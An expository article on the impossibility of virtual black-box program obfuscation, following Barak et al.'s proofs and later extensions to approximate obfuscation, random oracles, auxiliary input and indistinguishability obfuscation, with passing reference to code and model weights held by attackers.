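# Impossibility results for program obfuscation and what they imply for protected code and model weights

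## What does it mean to hide something in a program the attacker holds?

Program obfuscation is the rewriting of a computer program so that it still does its job but nobody can understand how. Software companies run rewriting algorithms, called obfuscators, over the code they ship to customers, to protect license checks, cryptographic keys and trade secrets. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) describes cryptographers' harder goal, which is to make reverse engineering not just cumbersome but infeasible, like reading a securely encrypted message without the key. In 2001 Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, on the most natural reading of "hide". Their proof does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker notion from the same 2001 paper that later became a central tool of theoretical cryptography. Both results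 matter to anyone who gives away code or neural network weights and hopes that the recipient will not find or remove something inside.

The idea of hiding a secret in a program the attacker holds is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman wanted a cipher that let anyone encrypt but only its owner decrypt. They had no convincing candidate, but they thought one might exist, partly because other people's machine code is so hard to read, as Barak, Goldreich and colleagues recount in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of the 2001 paper. Diffie and Hellman suggested taking an ordinary encryption program with the key inside, adding needless variables and statements, translating it into machine language and publishing the result. Anyone could run it to encrypt, and they hoped nobody could use it to work out how to decrypt.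 They called the tool that would do this a "one-way compiler". Cryptographers soon built public-key ciphers from number theory instead, and the compiler remained a suggestion.

By 2001, researchers hoped to use obfuscation for more purposes. Barak and colleagues imagine Alice, who has found a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that breaks the RSA cipher without revealing her factoring method. A vendor could mark each copy of a program with the buyer's identity, then obfuscate it so the buyer couldn't remove the mark. Someone could also publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result, which would let strangers compute on encrypted data. In each case, the holder can run the program freely but must learn nothing else from it.

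### A key, a behavior, a restriction

Hiding something in a program can mean different things. Some people want to protect a secret value, typically a cryptographic key that the program uses but its holder must not learn. Others want to hide a behavior that the program shows only on a secret trigger, such as a login routine that also accepts one extra password, or an image classifier that gives a wrong label whenever a certain pattern appears in the corner. (Machine-learning researchers call this behavior in a classifier a backdoor.) A seller may also want to limit what the holder can make the program do, as in a trial version that does not save files.

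Hiding a key fails once the attacker can write the key down. Hiding a behavior can fail much earlier, when the attacker notices that the program has a hidden behavior or disables it without ever finding it. A restriction, such as one that stops the program from saving files, can fail even if the attacker has learned nothing, because any edited copy that saves files is enough.

In Barak's example, all his email is encrypted, and a colleague needs the messages about one urgent project while he is on vacation. He writes her a short program that contains his decryption key, decrypts any message she gives it, and prints the text only if it contains the phrase "Foosball table". If she can read the program's code, she can copy the key or delete the check. If obfuscation hid everything except the program's input-output behavior, she could do neither. The trial version is a worse candidate for obfuscation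 because it contains no key, and a determined user could write the missing save routine from scratch.

### What possession adds

Outsiders have only black-box access, or oracle access, to a program that runs on its owner's server. They can submit inputs and see outputs, but nothing else. In a thesis on white-box cryptography (running ciphers on machines the attacker controls), Wyseur (2009) contrasts this with unrestricted access to the implementation. Here, "artifact" means any program or set of model weights to which the attacker has unrestricted access.

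An attacker who holds a program can run it as many times as they like. A server can lock an account after three wrong PINs, but if a program on the attacker's own disk checks a four-digit PIN, the attacker can find it in at most 10,000 tries. Building a counter into the program does not help, because the attacker can save a copy before the first try and go back to it after the third. The attacker can also stop the program at any instruction and read the memory, or change an instruction and see what happens to the output. Designers of cryptographic chips often mask intermediate values with fresh random numbers, but Bos and Michiels, of the chip maker NXP, point out that this defense does not carry over directly to a program the attacker holds, because the attacker can switch off its source of randomness.

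At best, obfuscation might make inspection useless and blind editing mostly useless. It cannot stop attackers from copying the program, rewinding it or running it as often as they like, so they can still find the four-digit PIN by trying every combination. Even a perfectly obfuscated program therefore protects less than the same program would on a server.

### Attackers, odds and two kinds of function

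Most of the theory concerns circuits. A circuit is a program in the form of a fixed network of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that takes inputs of one fixed length, such as a network that compares two 64-bit numbers. Ordinary programs, which theorists model as Turing machines, accept inputs of any length. This difference matters to the impossibility proof because one program in the proof has to take another as its input.

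The attacker is any algorithm, possibly randomized, that runs in polynomial time. This means its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a key of k = 128 bits, k³ is about two million steps, which a laptop does in a moment. Trying every key takes up to 2^128 steps, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which no computer will finish. The definition is crude, since it counts even k^100 steps as feasible, but it is convenient because a polynomial-time algorithm can call another one a polynomial number of times and still run in polynomial time.

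A probability is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other inverse power of k. The chance of guessing a k-bit key, 2^−k, is negligible, while 1/k^10 is not. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, an attacker who repeats it a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The usual candidate is multiplication of large primes. A computer can multiply two random thousand-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography assumes they do.

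Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, or seed, and no polynomial-time attacker can tell its outputs from the entries of a truly random table, even when the attacker chooses the inputs. For example, a bank's login token turns its key and the current time into a six-digit code, and seeing a thousand codes doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Hada (2000), in *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation*, pointed out that this guarantee holds only while the seed is unknown. If somebody writes the seed into a piece of code and gives the code away, the outputs may no longer look random to the recipient. Hada wanted an obfuscator to solve this problem.

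### The definition

Some secrets are beyond the help of any rewriting. Barak compares two programs that contain their author's credit card number. One prints the number when the input is 0, so every program that computes the same function must print it as well. In the other the number sits in a comment and has no effect on anything, and there a good obfuscator should leave no trace of it. The principle is that the new code should reveal nothing that the function itself does not reveal. Barak and colleagues call this the virtual black-box property, VBB for short, and make it exact. For circuits, an algorithm O is an obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

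- For every circuit C, the output O(C) is a circuit that computes the same function as C.
- There is a polynomial p such that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every C, where |C| is the size of C. (The name for this is polynomial slowdown.)
- For every polynomial-time attacker A there is a polynomial-time algorithm S, the simulator, and a negligible function α such that for every circuit C

  |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

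The size limit rules out obfuscators that replace the circuit with a table of all its outputs. Such a table would hide the original code perfectly, but for 64-bit inputs it would have 2^64 rows.

The inequality compares two experiments. On the left, the attacker A receives the obfuscated circuit, studies it by any means and answers 1 or 0. On the right, the simulator S never sees any code. The superscript in S^C means that S may submit inputs to C and read the outputs, and the string 1^|C|, which consists of |C| ones, gives S the circuit's size. The simulator is only a tool for comparison. If S answers 1 almost exactly as often with queries alone as A does with the code, then the code contributed nothing to A's answer. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for all circuits.

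An obfuscator that returns programs unchanged can violate the condition. Let C accept one secret 128-bit password and reject everything else, and let O return C unchanged, with the password readable in the code. The attacker reads the password and outputs its first bit, so Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] is 1 for half of all passwords and 0 for the other half. A simulator that makes a million queries has a probability of about 3 × 10^−33 of hitting a randomly chosen password. If it misses, it has almost no information about the first bit, so on average it outputs 1 about equally often for both halves. For many passwords, the attacker's and simulator's probabilities of outputting 1 therefore differ by around one half or more, so O is not an obfuscator.

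Barak and colleagues use the circuit's size as the security parameter, so padding a small circuit with idle gates raises the security level. Later presentations may express the same idea with a separate security parameter, as Block (2026) does in the lecture slides *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*.

### Why a single bit

The attacker in this definition produces only one bit, though a real attacker would like the whole key. Barak and colleagues considered four versions of the definition. In the most demanding, the simulator must produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from the attacker's. The second requires only output that stands in some chosen relation to the original program, the third only the value of some function of the program, and the fourth only the answer to a yes-or-no question about it. They chose the fourth because they wanted to prove an impossibility, and if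 no obfuscator can protect even one bit, none can meet the stronger versions.

The two most demanding versions also collapse for a rather silly reason. Suppose the attacker just outputs the code it was given. To match that, the simulator would have to write a working program for the same function after nothing but queries, and for a pseudorandom function this is infeasible. So the obfuscator fails the test, although the attacker has understood nothing and extracted nothing. (Readers who consult several sources should know that Barak, in his survey for a general audience, words the definition in the most demanding way.)

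Hada had already run into this problem after first trying a definition that was too weak. That definition compared the attacker's output with the simulator's when the function's seed is random. Any obfuscator satisfies it, because the simulator can pick its own seed, obfuscate that function and run the attacker on the result, which gives output with exactly the right distribution. Hada therefore compared the obfuscated code and the output together, so that the output had to fit that particular code. But then an attacker who repeats the code defeats every obfuscator, unless the program can be written from queries alone. Hada settled for defining security against one specified attacker at a time. Barak and colleagues instead considered all attackers but limited them to a shorter output.

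A definition limited to one-bit answers still covers every bit of a key, because "Is the seventh bit of the key a 1?" is a yes-or-no question, and there is one like it for every position. Even so, Barak and colleagues concede that their definition is too weak for the wide range of applications they had listed, which makes it more striking that the definition is impossible to meet.

### Functions with nothing to hide

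An attacker can sometimes recover a program from queries alone. Hada gives the function f(x) = x ⊕ s, which flips the bits of x wherever the secret string s has a 1. An attacker who submits all zeros gets s as the output. A function that tests whether x is smaller than a secret 64-bit number takes more queries, but an attacker can find the number in 64 by halving the range each time. Such functions are learnable from queries, meaning that black-box access is enough to write a program that computes them.

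For such functions, an obfuscator that returns its input unchanged is perfectly secure, even under the strongest definitions. With Hada's function, the simulator obtains s with one query, writes out the code, and then does whatever the attacker would have done. Barak and colleagues state the general rule that if a learning algorithm can reconstruct a function exactly from queries, the program it produces can serve as the obfuscation.

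This is little help to the owner of s. VBB guarantees only that the code will reveal no more than a black box would, and it doesn't limit what the black box reveals to someone with unlimited queries. Code can reveal more than a black box only when queries are not enough to learn the function, as with the password checker or a pseudorandom function. Barak and colleagues therefore had to look among such functions for their counterexample, which no efficient attacker can learn from queries but whose source anyone can recover from any code that computes it.

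## Why can no obfuscator turn every program into a black box?

The proof starts with two programs rather than one. Barak and colleagues call them C and D. Both contain the same two secrets, α and β, which are random strings of k bits:

- C(x) = β if x = α, and k zeros for every other x.
- D(P) = 1 if the program P outputs β on the input α, and 0 otherwise.

C is a password checker that gives a secret reply to the right password. D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that program on α and compares the output with β. (Programs that take other programs as input are nothing unusual. Compilers and virus scanners do it too.)

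An attacker who holds obfuscated versions of both programs only has to run D on C. An obfuscator may not change what a program computes, so the obfuscated C still outputs β on α, and the obfuscated D still tests for exactly that. D therefore always outputs 1. Making the programs unreadable doesn't prevent this, because the attacker runs them without reading them.

*Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014), a blog post that retells the proof for programmers, calls this attacker Alice. Her counterpart Sam can only query the two programs, which sit inside an armored box. He can send C any string and D any program he knows how to write, but he can't send C to D because he has no code for C.

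Sam can still try to guess α or β. Suppose k is 128 and he gets 2^40 queries, about 1.1 trillion, which take almost thirteen days at a million queries a second. Each string he sends to C equals α with a probability of about 2^−128. Each program he sends to D outputs some string on α, and that string equals β with the same probability. Writing a program that outputs a different guess for every input doesn't help, because D only runs it on α. His chance of ever seeing anything except zeros is about 2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or one in 3 × 10^26.

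### From the attack to a contradiction

This doesn't contradict the VBB definition yet. Alice's answer is always 1, and a simulator that ignored its black boxes and always answered 1 would match her perfectly. Barak and colleagues therefore add a dummy program, Z, which outputs k zeros on every input. If Alice gets an obfuscated Z in place of C and runs D on it, the answer is 0, unless β happens to consist of zeros only. That happens with probability 2^−128. (In the 2001 version, Barak and colleagues gave Alice's probability of getting a 1 here as exactly 0, and later versions have the correct figure.)

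To match Alice, the simulator has to answer 1 when it queries C and D, and 0 when it queries Z and D. But it can only send queries, and C and Z look the same until a query hits one of the secrets. If the simulator answers 1 with probability q in the first case, it must therefore answer 1 with the same probability in the second, to within 2^−88. So q would have to be close to both 1 and 0. The simulator does best by setting q to one half, which leaves an error of one half in each case, while the definition allows only a negligible error.

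Alice learns whether C has a secret reply, but Sam doesn't. This is only one bit, and it needn't be valuable to anybody. In the blog post's version, D outputs a secret bit instead of a 1, but a footnote adds that the proof works even if the bit isn't secret.

No program can compute D as defined above, because P might run forever on α and D would then never output 0. Barak and colleagues solve this by having D output 0 if P has not finished after a certain number of steps. This time limit must be long enough for the obfuscated C to finish, and it may be slower than the original. They assume that C takes ten steps per input bit, or 1,280 steps for a 128-bit input. For ordinary programs, the definition limits how much the obfuscator can increase running time as well as size, so there is a polynomial p such that the obfuscated C finishes within p(1,280) steps. If p(t) is t², for instance, D needs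 to wait about 1.6 million steps. Since p depends on the obfuscator, anyone who wants to refute a particular obfuscator can look at its p before writing D.

Alice can measure how long a program runs on any input. To keep the comparison fair, Sam can attach a step limit to each query and learn whether the program finishes within it. This doesn't help him, because the running time of C reveals nothing.

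### One program instead of two

The VBB definition covers an attacker who gets a single obfuscated program. An obfuscator could satisfy it and still fail when the attacker gets two related programs, and a vendor might decide never to ship C and D together. Barak and colleagues therefore combine the two into one program, C#D, which takes one extra input bit as a selector. If the selector is 0, the program runs C on the rest of the input, and if it is 1, it runs D.

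Sam learns exactly as much from one box containing C#D as from two boxes containing C and D. Alice, however, can separate the two programs. She makes two copies of the obfuscated program and fixes the selector at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. One copy now behaves like C and the other like D, however thoroughly the obfuscator mixed their code. She runs the D copy on the C copy and gets a 1. If the program was Z#D, she gets a 0, except with probability 2^−128. This lets her tell C#D from Z#D, which Sam can't do.

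This completes the proof that no VBB obfuscator exists for ordinary programs, modeled as Turing machines. The proof needs no unproven assumption. It also applies to obfuscators with unlimited running time, because it does not depend on how the obfuscator produces its output.

Barak and colleagues also mention a definition of security that compares how well an attacker can tell two obfuscated programs apart with how well someone limited to queries can tell the originals apart. This definition looks slightly weaker than VBB, but no obfuscator can meet it for every program either. Alice can almost always tell the obfuscated versions of C#D and Z#D apart, while Sam, who can only query the originals, almost never can.

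### Why the argument fails for circuits

The argument above does not rule out an obfuscator that handles only circuits, because a circuit accepts only inputs of one fixed length. Barak and colleagues show that an obfuscator for Turing machines would yield one for circuits, but not the reverse, so circuits might be easier to obfuscate.

When C and D are separate circuits, D can have enough input wires to take the description of the obfuscated C as input, because the definition limits how much larger than C the obfuscated version can be.

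This stops working when C and D are combined into a single circuit, C#D. Suppose D accepts descriptions of up to 10,000 bits. Then C#D has more than 10,000 input wires, so its description is longer than 10,000 bits. Alice gets her copy of C by fixing one wire of C#D, which leaves a circuit almost as large, so its description is too long for D. Raising D's limit to a million bits doesn't help, because C#D and Alice's copy of C then grow past a million bits too.

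The original C needs only a few hundred gates to compare 128 bits and give a reply, so it would fit into D easily. But Alice has only an obfuscated copy. She could try to simplify it now that she has fixed the selector, but the definition doesn't require an obfuscator to produce circuits that can be simplified.

### Feeding a circuit in gate by gate

Barak and colleagues avoid this problem with a new version of D that never has to take in a whole circuit. Alice instead submits her copy of C to D one gate at a time. She needs the output of C on α, but D can't simply reveal α, because Sam would then learn it too. D therefore gives out α in encrypted form and computes on the encrypted bits for anyone who asks.

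The encryption scheme is standard and encrypts one bit at a time. To encrypt a bit b, it picks a random string r, computes one pseudorandom bit f_K(r) with a secret key K, and outputs the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b). Without K, f_K(r) looks random, so the pair reveals nothing about b. If r has 128 bits, each encrypted bit is 129 bits long.

The new D contains K, α and β. It has three parts, and again a selector chooses between them:

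- E takes a number i and outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Hom takes two encrypted bits and the truth table of a gate. It decrypts the two bits, applies the gate to them and outputs an encryption of the result.
- B takes k encrypted bits and decrypts them. If the result is β, it outputs α.

Alice asks E for all 128 encrypted bits of α, then goes through the gates in her copy of C in order. If the first gate computes the AND of input bits 3 and 7, she sends Hom the encryptions of the third and seventh bits of α together with the table for AND, and gets back an encryption of the gate's output. She can't read any of these bits, but she can send the new one to Hom when a later gate needs it. After the last gate she holds the 128 encrypted bits of C(α), which is β. She sends them to B and receives α.

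For example, suppose the secrets are two bits long, with α = 10 and β = 01. A circuit for C can output 0 as its first bit and "first input bit and not second input bit" as its second. This gives 01 on the input 10 and 00 on everything else. Alice gets encryptions of 1 and 0 from E. She sends both to Hom with a table that contains only zeros, and Hom returns an encryption of 0. She sends them again with the table for "first and not second", and Hom returns an encryption of 1. B decrypts the two results to 01, which is β, so it outputs 10.

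All of Alice's queries are short, whatever the size of her circuit. With 128-bit secrets, a query to Hom has 129 + 129 + 4 = 262 bits, and a query to B, the longest kind, has 128 × 129 = 16,512 bits. If the obfuscator expands C to a billion gates, Alice needs about a billion queries, but D doesn't have to grow.

Computing on encrypted bits is called homomorphic encryption, and in 2001 nobody knew how to do it for arbitrary programs without the key. Barak recounts that Ronald Rivest and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1978 and that Craig Gentry found the first plausible method in 2009. The proof didn't need such a method because Hom contains the key, which makes the computation trivial. But Gentry's discovery allows a shorter proof. If anyone can compute on encrypted bits without the key, Hom is unnecessary, and the program only has to give out an encryption of α and recognize an encryption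 of β.

### Why Sam gets nothing from the new D

Sam can use E, Hom and B as Alice can, but he doesn't have the gates of C. He can run C only through the box, which takes unencrypted inputs, and he has α only in encrypted form. With Hom he can evaluate any circuit he writes, but he doesn't know how to write one that turns α into β.

Barak and colleagues still have to show that Sam can't get α from D in some cleverer way. B is the easiest part to handle. It reacts only to an encryption of β, and nothing else in D depends on β, so each query to B succeeds with probability 2^−128.

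Hom is more worrying, because it decrypts anything Sam sends it. The proof deals with this by using a hybrid argument, which compares Hom with a broken version that ignores Sam's queries and always returns an encryption of 0. If Sam can't tell the two versions apart, the real Hom is as useless to him as the broken one. To show that he can't, the proof replaces Hom's answers one at a time. Suppose Sam makes a million queries, and replacing all the answers changes his chance of success by one tenth. Then at least one replacement must change it by at least one ten-millionth. But that replacement only swapped an encryption of 1 for an encryption of 0, so anybody could use Sam to tell the two encryptions apart slightly better than by chance, and the encryption scheme would be insecure. In general, the gap shrinks by a factor equal to the number of queries, which is polynomial, so a gap that was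 not negligible at the start is not negligible at the end.

This argument requires more than the most basic kind of security from the scheme. During the test of one replaced answer, Hom must still answer Sam's earlier queries honestly, which requires decrypting strings that Sam has chosen. The scheme must therefore stay secure against attackers who could have strings of their choice decrypted before they see the encryption they want to read. The scheme with f_K meets this requirement if f is a pseudorandom function.

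Once Hom returns only encryptions of 0, Sam has only the encrypted bits of α that he got from E. By the same reasoning, he can't tell if these are replaced with encryptions of 0 too. After that, nothing he sees depends on α, so he can only guess it, which succeeds with probability 2^−128.

Encryption uses random strings, but a circuit always gives the same output on the same input. D therefore computes its "random" strings from the query itself, using a second pseudorandom function with a second key. Sam can't tell these strings from random ones either.

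The rest of the proof works as before. Alice splits an obfuscated C#D into a copy of C and a copy of D, evaluates the C copy gate by gate and receives α. She then enters α into the C copy and answers 1 if the output is not all zeros. She therefore answers 1 for C#D, unless β is all zeros, and always answers 0 for Z#D, because Z outputs only zeros. Sam's answers hardly differ between the two. So if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator for circuits exists. The proof needs this assumption because it uses pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function.

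### A family of programs that give up their source

In the 2001 version, B output just a 1 when it recognized β. This was enough to rule out obfuscators, and Barak and colleagues remark in the full version that an attacker only needs to test whether a circuit turns α into β. But they have B output α there, because an attacker who knows α can do far more than answer a yes-or-no question.

The proof of this adds another secret string, γ, and a third program, C*. On the input α, C* outputs γ and the complete code of D, and on every other input it outputs zeros.

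The full program combines C, D and C*, with a selector to choose between them. Every choice of α, β, γ and the keys gives a different program, and together these programs form the unobfuscatable family.

Suppose Alice gets any circuit that computes the same function as one of these programs. She splits it into copies of C, D and C*, and uses the copies of C and D to find α as before. Then she enters α into the copy of C, which gives her β, and into the copy of C*, which gives her γ and the code of D. With these she can write out the original program exactly. This takes time roughly quadratic in the circuit's running time, because she makes about one query per gate and runs the circuit for each query.

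Alice can recover the original source from any equivalent circuit, even one that an engineer wrote from scratch with a completely different arrangement of gates. She can do this because Barak and colleagues put the source in the program, behind α. The hard part was making α available to everyone who has the code but to nobody who can only query the program.

Sam never finds α, so he sees only zeros from C*. He can distinguish γ from a fresh random string only negligibly better than by tossing a coin, because γ doesn't affect any answer he is likely to see.

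The unobfuscatable family rules out more than the VBB definition. In the proof for ordinary programs, whoever wrote D had to know how much the obfuscator slows programs down, so each obfuscator had its own counterexample. The family defeats all obfuscators. An obfuscator fails on it even with unlimited computing time, and even if it only has to work on a non-negligible fraction of the family. It also fails if it only has to hide the first bit of γ from one attacker whose method everyone knows in advance. Barak and colleagues note that their result also rules out obfuscators that meet Hada's definitions, which they describe as stronger than their own.

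### Removing the assumption

The theorem for circuits still assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Barak and colleagues remove this assumption for every obfuscator that runs in polynomial time by showing that such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

Suppose a circuit contains a secret string α and a secret bit b, and outputs b on the input α and 0 on every other input. Let f be the function that takes α, b and a string r, and outputs the obfuscated version of this circuit, with r supplying the obfuscator's random choices. If the obfuscator is efficient, f is easy to compute.

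Anyone who could invert f would learn b. A circuit with b = 1 outputs a 1 on some input, while a circuit with b = 0 never does. Obfuscation preserves this difference, so any α, b and r that the inverter finds must include the correct b. But under VBB security, the obfuscated circuit reveals no more about b than queries do, and queries return 0 until one of them hits α. If α is 128 bits long, someone making 2^40 queries would guess b correctly with a probability barely above one half. An efficient inverter would do noticeably better, so none exists, and f is a one-way function.

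An efficient VBB obfuscator would therefore imply that one-way functions exist, but if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator for circuits does. So efficient VBB obfuscators are impossible, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Ruling out circuit obfuscators that need more than polynomial time still requires assuming that one-way functions exist, because f would no longer be easy to compute.

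### Code as an input

Before Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can turn every program into a black box, there were decent reasons to expect that one could. They joked that programs are naturally unintelligible and that programmers have to work hard to keep them readable. There were also theoretical reasons. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to every nontrivial question about what a program computes. These results suggested that the only useful thing anyone could do with a sufficiently confusing program was run it.

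Alice's attack on ordinary programs is compatible with that conclusion because she never analyzes anything; she runs D, which runs C. Even in the circuit version, she only copies gates into queries, without knowing what they are for. So a program can be too confusing for its holder to analyze and still reveal more than a black box, because the holder can give its code to another program as input.

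Alice also keeps her copy when the experiment is over. In the blog post's example of a program that signs certificates, she can go on signing forever, while Sam can sign only as long as he has access to the box. Limiting the attacker's answer to one bit excludes this advantage, but the proof shows that her copy still helps her.

According to Barak and colleagues, all their impossibility proofs rely on the fact that a program is a short description of a function. With 128-bit inputs, the full table of C's outputs has 2^128 rows. Sam can look up as many rows as he has time for, but he can never collect the whole table, and it would be too long for D to read anyway. Alice has a circuit that computes the same table with perhaps only a few thousand gates, and she can pass it to D whole or gate by gate. She loses this advantage over Sam if the function is learnable from queries, because then he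 can write his own program for it and give that to D.

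## How far does the impossibility reach?

No vendor has a reason to ship a program from the unobfuscatable family. Each program in the family outputs its own source code to anyone who enters the string α, and contains a part whose only purpose is to help someone who has the code find α. Barak and colleagues call the counterexample "somewhat contrived". A company that wants to protect a license check could reasonably reply that its own program does neither of these things.

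The strength of this reply depends on whether the impossibility survives when the obfuscator has an easier task, and whether it extends to programs that people actually use. We already know that unlimited computing time doesn't help the obfuscator.

### Programs that are sometimes wrong

An obfuscator that may introduce a few errors has more freedom. Barak and colleagues allow the obfuscated program to be wrong on any given input with a small probability ε over the obfuscator's random choices. They require this bound for every input because an average over inputs can be meaningless. For example, a program that checks digital signatures rejects nearly everything, and nobody without the signing key can find a string that it accepts. A useless program that rejects everything would therefore agree with it on every input they could find.

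Alice's attack can fail against such an obfuscator, because her queries to Hom depend on the gates in her copy of C. An obfuscator designed to defeat her could pick one of exponentially many circuits for C, compute which queries Alice will make with that circuit, and return a wrong answer to one of them. Any particular query then gets a wrong answer for only a few of the possible circuits, so the errors stay within ε even though Alice encounters one every time.

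Barak and colleagues repair the attack by letting Alice disguise her queries. Hom now takes an additional random string from its user and returns a fresh random encryption of the result. Sam can't exploit his control over this string, because Hom passes it through a pseudorandom function first. Alice's queries now depend on her circuit only through two hidden bits and a truth table, which have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible combinations. Each answer is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 64ε, whichever circuit the obfuscator chose. If ε is one in a billion and the circuit has a thousand gates, the probability that Hom answers at least one of Alice's queries incorrectly is at most 0.0064%.

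This left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if its programs only had to be right on most inputs. In 2013, Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth showed that it cannot always do so, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist (one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but easy to invert only with a secret). According to *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015), there is a family of programs whose key stays completely hidden from anyone who can only query the program, yet anyone can recover the key from code that agrees with the program on slightly more than half of all inputs. Requiring much less accuracy would be of little use, because when a function outputs a single bit, either a program that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1 is already right on at least half of the inputs.

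Canetti and colleagues use this result to rule out another way around the impossibility. Cryptographers often analyze hash functions as if they were random oracles, meaning public tables of truly random values. An obfuscator might work if both it and the programs it produces could consult such a table. But if one did, somebody without the table could imitate it. They would make up random values during the obfuscation, run the finished program on many random inputs, and ship it with the made-up values that these test runs used. If the program later looks up a value that isn't on the list, it uses a new random one, which may be wrong.

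More test runs make such errors rarer. For an obfuscated program with 10,000 gates and an obfuscator that looked up 1,000 values, a billion test runs limit the additional errors to at most 1% of inputs. The list doesn't weaken security, because anyone with the program and the random oracle could have run the same tests. The result would be an ordinary obfuscator whose programs are right on most inputs, which Bitansky and Paneth had already ruled out.

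### Simple programs

The impossibility also extends to some simple programs, if factoring a certain kind of large number is infeasible. Under that assumption, Barak and colleagues show that the unobfuscatable family has a version in TC0, the class of circuits made of threshold gates in a number of layers that stays fixed however long the input gets. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

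These programs mostly compute pseudorandom functions, both for the encryption and for the "random" strings. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had already designed pseudorandom functions that fit into TC0 and are secure if factoring is hard. With these functions, the whole family of programs fits into TC0 too.

A class of programs too weak to contain the counterexample would also lack many useful cryptographic algorithms. Barak and colleagues therefore conclude that restricting programs by their computing power offers little hope of avoiding the impossibility result.

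### Keys that anyone can read off the code

Another reply to the theorem is that VBB may be the wrong definition. Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler, for example, only had to stop strangers from decrypting, and a weaker definition might be enough for that.

Barak and colleagues rule this out by building ciphers, signature schemes and pseudorandom functions that are secure in the usual sense but whose key anyone can compute from any code that runs them. The signature scheme is the easiest to follow. Take any secure scheme with signing key SK, and a program P from the unobfuscatable family with its secret string γ. In the new scheme, a signature on a message m has three parts:

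- the ordinary signature on m,
- P(m), the output of P on m,
- SK ⊕ γ, the signing key with its bits flipped wherever γ has a 1.

Verification uses only the first part of a signature. Someone who collects signatures can query P through the second part, but γ still looks random to them, so they learn nothing about SK from the third part. But anyone who has a program that produces these signatures also has code that computes P, and from that code they can recover γ and then SK.

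A one-way compiler that accepts every secure cipher would therefore reveal the secret key of some of them, whatever definition of obfuscation it was designed to meet. This doesn't rule out public-key encryption, or particular ciphers that stay secure when their encryption programs are published.

The extensions so far make things much harder for anyone who wants a general-purpose obfuscator. They do less to answer the complaint that the examples are contrived, because engineers can avoid designing such schemes, and none would append SK ⊕ γ to a signature.

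### Natural programs and attackers who know more

In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai noted that one could still hope to obfuscate most programs of interest, but argued that this was unlikely. Their attacker has auxiliary input, which is information besides the obfuscated program.

They consider this the normal case. Suppose an executive gives her assistant a program that decrypts only messages about travel. A month later she gives him a second program, with the same key inside, that decrypts only messages about recruiting. When he studies the second program, he still has the first. A useful guarantee should cover this, so Goldwasser and Kalai give the extra information z to both the attacker and the simulator:

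|Pr[A(O(C), z) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|, z) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Auxiliary input is dependent if it may depend on the program C, as the travel program does. It is independent if it is fixed before C is chosen at random from its class. For example, an assistant who also holds another employer's signing program, with an unrelated key, has independent auxiliary input.

Even independent information z can make simulation harder. The original definition covers every attacker, including one with z built in, but it lets the simulator depend on the attacker. A simulator for that attacker could therefore have the solution to some hard problem about z built in. If z arrives only as an input, the simulator has to solve the problem itself.

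Goldwasser and Kalai's result covers functions with what they call super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Such a function has a list of inputs whose outputs look, to any efficient observer, as if they contained more randomness than the obfuscated program can store. Suppose a pseudorandom function outputs one bit, the list has a million inputs, and the obfuscated program is 100,000 bits long. A million truly random bits can take 2^1,000,000 values, but programs of 100,000 bits can produce at most 2^100,000 of them, so almost certainly no program of that length could reproduce truly random outputs. If Sam, who can only query the function, could write a program of that length that reproduces its outputs, he could tell them from random bits, which pseudorandomness rules out. Alice already has such a program, because she was given the obfuscated one.

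All pseudorandom functions have this property without an added trap. So do all secure encryption algorithms and all secure randomized signature algorithms, provided they derive their random choices from a pseudorandom function with a secret key.

Goldwasser and Kalai still need auxiliary input that turns Alice's advantage into a single bit. Let z be a program that contains a secret bit b and releases it to anyone who submits a program of at most 100,000 bits with the right outputs on all million inputs. Alice submits her obfuscated code and gets b. Sam has no such program, but he has the code of z and might find b in it, so z must be obfuscated too. Therefore, with dependent auxiliary input, either no obfuscator can protect programs like z, or none can protect any class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

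For independent auxiliary input, they prove an outright impossibility, but only for a smaller class called filter functions, which compute C(x) only for a user who also supplies a proof of some fact about x. For example, a program might sign a logical formula only for someone who supplies values that make the formula true. The user's proof must be easy to check, and finding it must be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No obfuscator can protect the filter function if C is a pseudorandom function, or an encryption or signature algorithm of the kind described above. The auxiliary input in the impossibility proof is an obfuscated filter function with an unrelated key, similar to the assistant's program from the other employer.

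### An impossibility that follows from indistinguishability obfuscation

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, removed the either-or by using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which makes the obfuscated versions of any two circuits with the same size and function impossible to tell apart efficiently. They proved that if iO exists, VBB obfuscation with auxiliary input is impossible for every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. In 2014 cryptographers had only candidate constructions of iO. They have since built it from well-studied assumptions, so the result's dependence on iO is a smaller reservation than it was.

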